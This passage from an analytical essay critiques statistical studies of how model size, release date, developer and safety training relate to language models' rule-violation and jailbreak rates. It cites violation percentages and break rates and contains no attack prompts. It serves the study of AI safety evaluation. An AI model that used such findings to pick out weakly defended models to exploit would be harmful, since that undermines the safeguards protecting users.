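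The apparent effect of release date could easily reflect differences between developers. The general-purpose Llama models in the sample all date from 2024, while the Qwen and Gemma models include much newer ones. Llama models broke the rules 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for Qwen and 64% for Gemma. If Meta had done less safety training than Alibaba and Google, some of that difference could appear in the regression as a benefit of later release. Giving each model family its own intercept would be a useful check.

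The 45 models are also not fully independent. Fourteen of the open-weight models are versions of others in the sample that were trained further on clinical material. Half of these medical versions were safer than their originals. Each is the same size as its original and inherits much of its behavior, so it adds less information than an unrelated model would, and the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

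Even a perfect estimate of release date's effect would not measure safety effort alone, because newer models of a given size are also more capable. Nakao and Takemoto cite an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model would be as capable as one about 11 times its size from a year earlier. The 13 points could therefore come from capability alone, safety effort alone or any mixture of the two.

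Finally, the instructions were plain requests with no jailbreak. Howe et al. and Pal both found that larger models in a family usually refuse more of these requests, so the effect of size here fits the earlier evidence. That effect does not show that larger models resist an attacker better, and Nakao and Takemoto list jailbreaks as future work.

Their result seems to contradict that of Costa and colleagues, who found that family explained nearly everything and size nothing, but the two studies measured different behavior in different models. Claude, the family that stands out most in both, is closed, so it could not be included in a regression that needs parameter counts. Families also differ widely in Nakao and Takemoto's full sample, with average violation rates ranging from 13.5% for Claude to 81% for Llama. The two teams also handled overlapping causes differently. Costa and colleagues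 attributed to family all the variation it could explain and did not adjust for date, while Nakao and Takemoto estimated the effect of family after accounting for size and date.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities that grow fast and then collapse, such as epidemics. The correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.42 across 28 models in their main test. The pattern held when they gave each company its own baseline, when they left out one company at a time, and when they repeated the analysis on ten models from OpenAI alone.

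They then tested Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and together they made them worse than expected from their separate effects. For studying jailbreaks, the same four-way comparison would be better than another correlation across companies. However, it would not isolate safety training, because post-training teaches a model to be helpful as well as to refuse.

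### What regression cannot fix

Statistical adjustment works only for differences that someone has measured, and nobody outside the companies has measured safety effort. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gives an idea of how large the effect of that unmeasured difference can be. The new safety data lowered the average break rate by 24 points for one pre-training recipe, as described earlier, and by 14 and 16 points for two others. The researchers had predicted an increase even though they knew exactly what was in both sets of data, so an outsider's rating of a company's safety training could easily have the wrong sign.

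A hidden difference that large could account for the whole effect of model size in the hospital robot study. The bias equals the missing factor's effect multiplied by its average change per step in model size. Suppose that better safety data cuts violations by 24 points, and that a model one standard deviation larger is 44 percentage points more likely to have received it. The bias would then be 24 × 0.44, or about 10.5 points, the same as the estimated effect of model size. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different tests, but the assumptions are not extreme.

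Family fixed effects remove only the part of the hidden effort that stays constant within a family. Extra safety training for a family's larger models can still hide or reverse the effect of size, as an earlier example showed. Effort does vary within real families. Nakao and Takemoto measured a 93% violation rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo and an average of 37% for all the GPT models. Using one baseline for the whole GPT family would mean assuming that OpenAI's safety training was equally good for every model. Limiting each family to one generation keeps effort closer to constant but leaves even fewer models to compare.

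The small number of developers also limits this analysis. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tend to fall to the same attacks. The 22 models in their competition therefore count for fewer than 22 independent cases. If each company's models were all alike, there would be only eight cases, and the interval around the correlation of 0.31 would widen to between −0.50 and 0.83. The correct interval lies somewhere between this one and the earlier one. Testing more models from the same companies would help only a little, and very few companies build frontier models.

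Some combinations of capability and safety effort are missing altogether. Small models exist with every amount of safety training, including none, but companies do not normally release their most capable models without a good deal of it. Suppose that capability and effort are equal in all of the available models, at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two quite different formulas then fit the data perfectly:

| Model | Capability (C) | Safety effort (S) | Only effort matters: 70 − 10S | Only capability matters: 70 − 10C |
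|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Released | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Released | 3 | 3 | 40% | 40% |
| Released | 4 | 4 | 30% | 30% |
| Not available | 4 | 1 | 60% | 30% |

The formulas give different predictions for the last row, a highly capable model from a developer that spent little on defense. Real data are less tidy, so a regression program will usually return an answer, but for models like this one the answer depends mostly on the form of the formula. Data from small models cannot settle the question either, because the effect of scale may depend on how much safety training a model has had, as the experiments that varied the two separately suggest. Nobody can estimate that dependence at the frontier from models that all received a lot of safety training.
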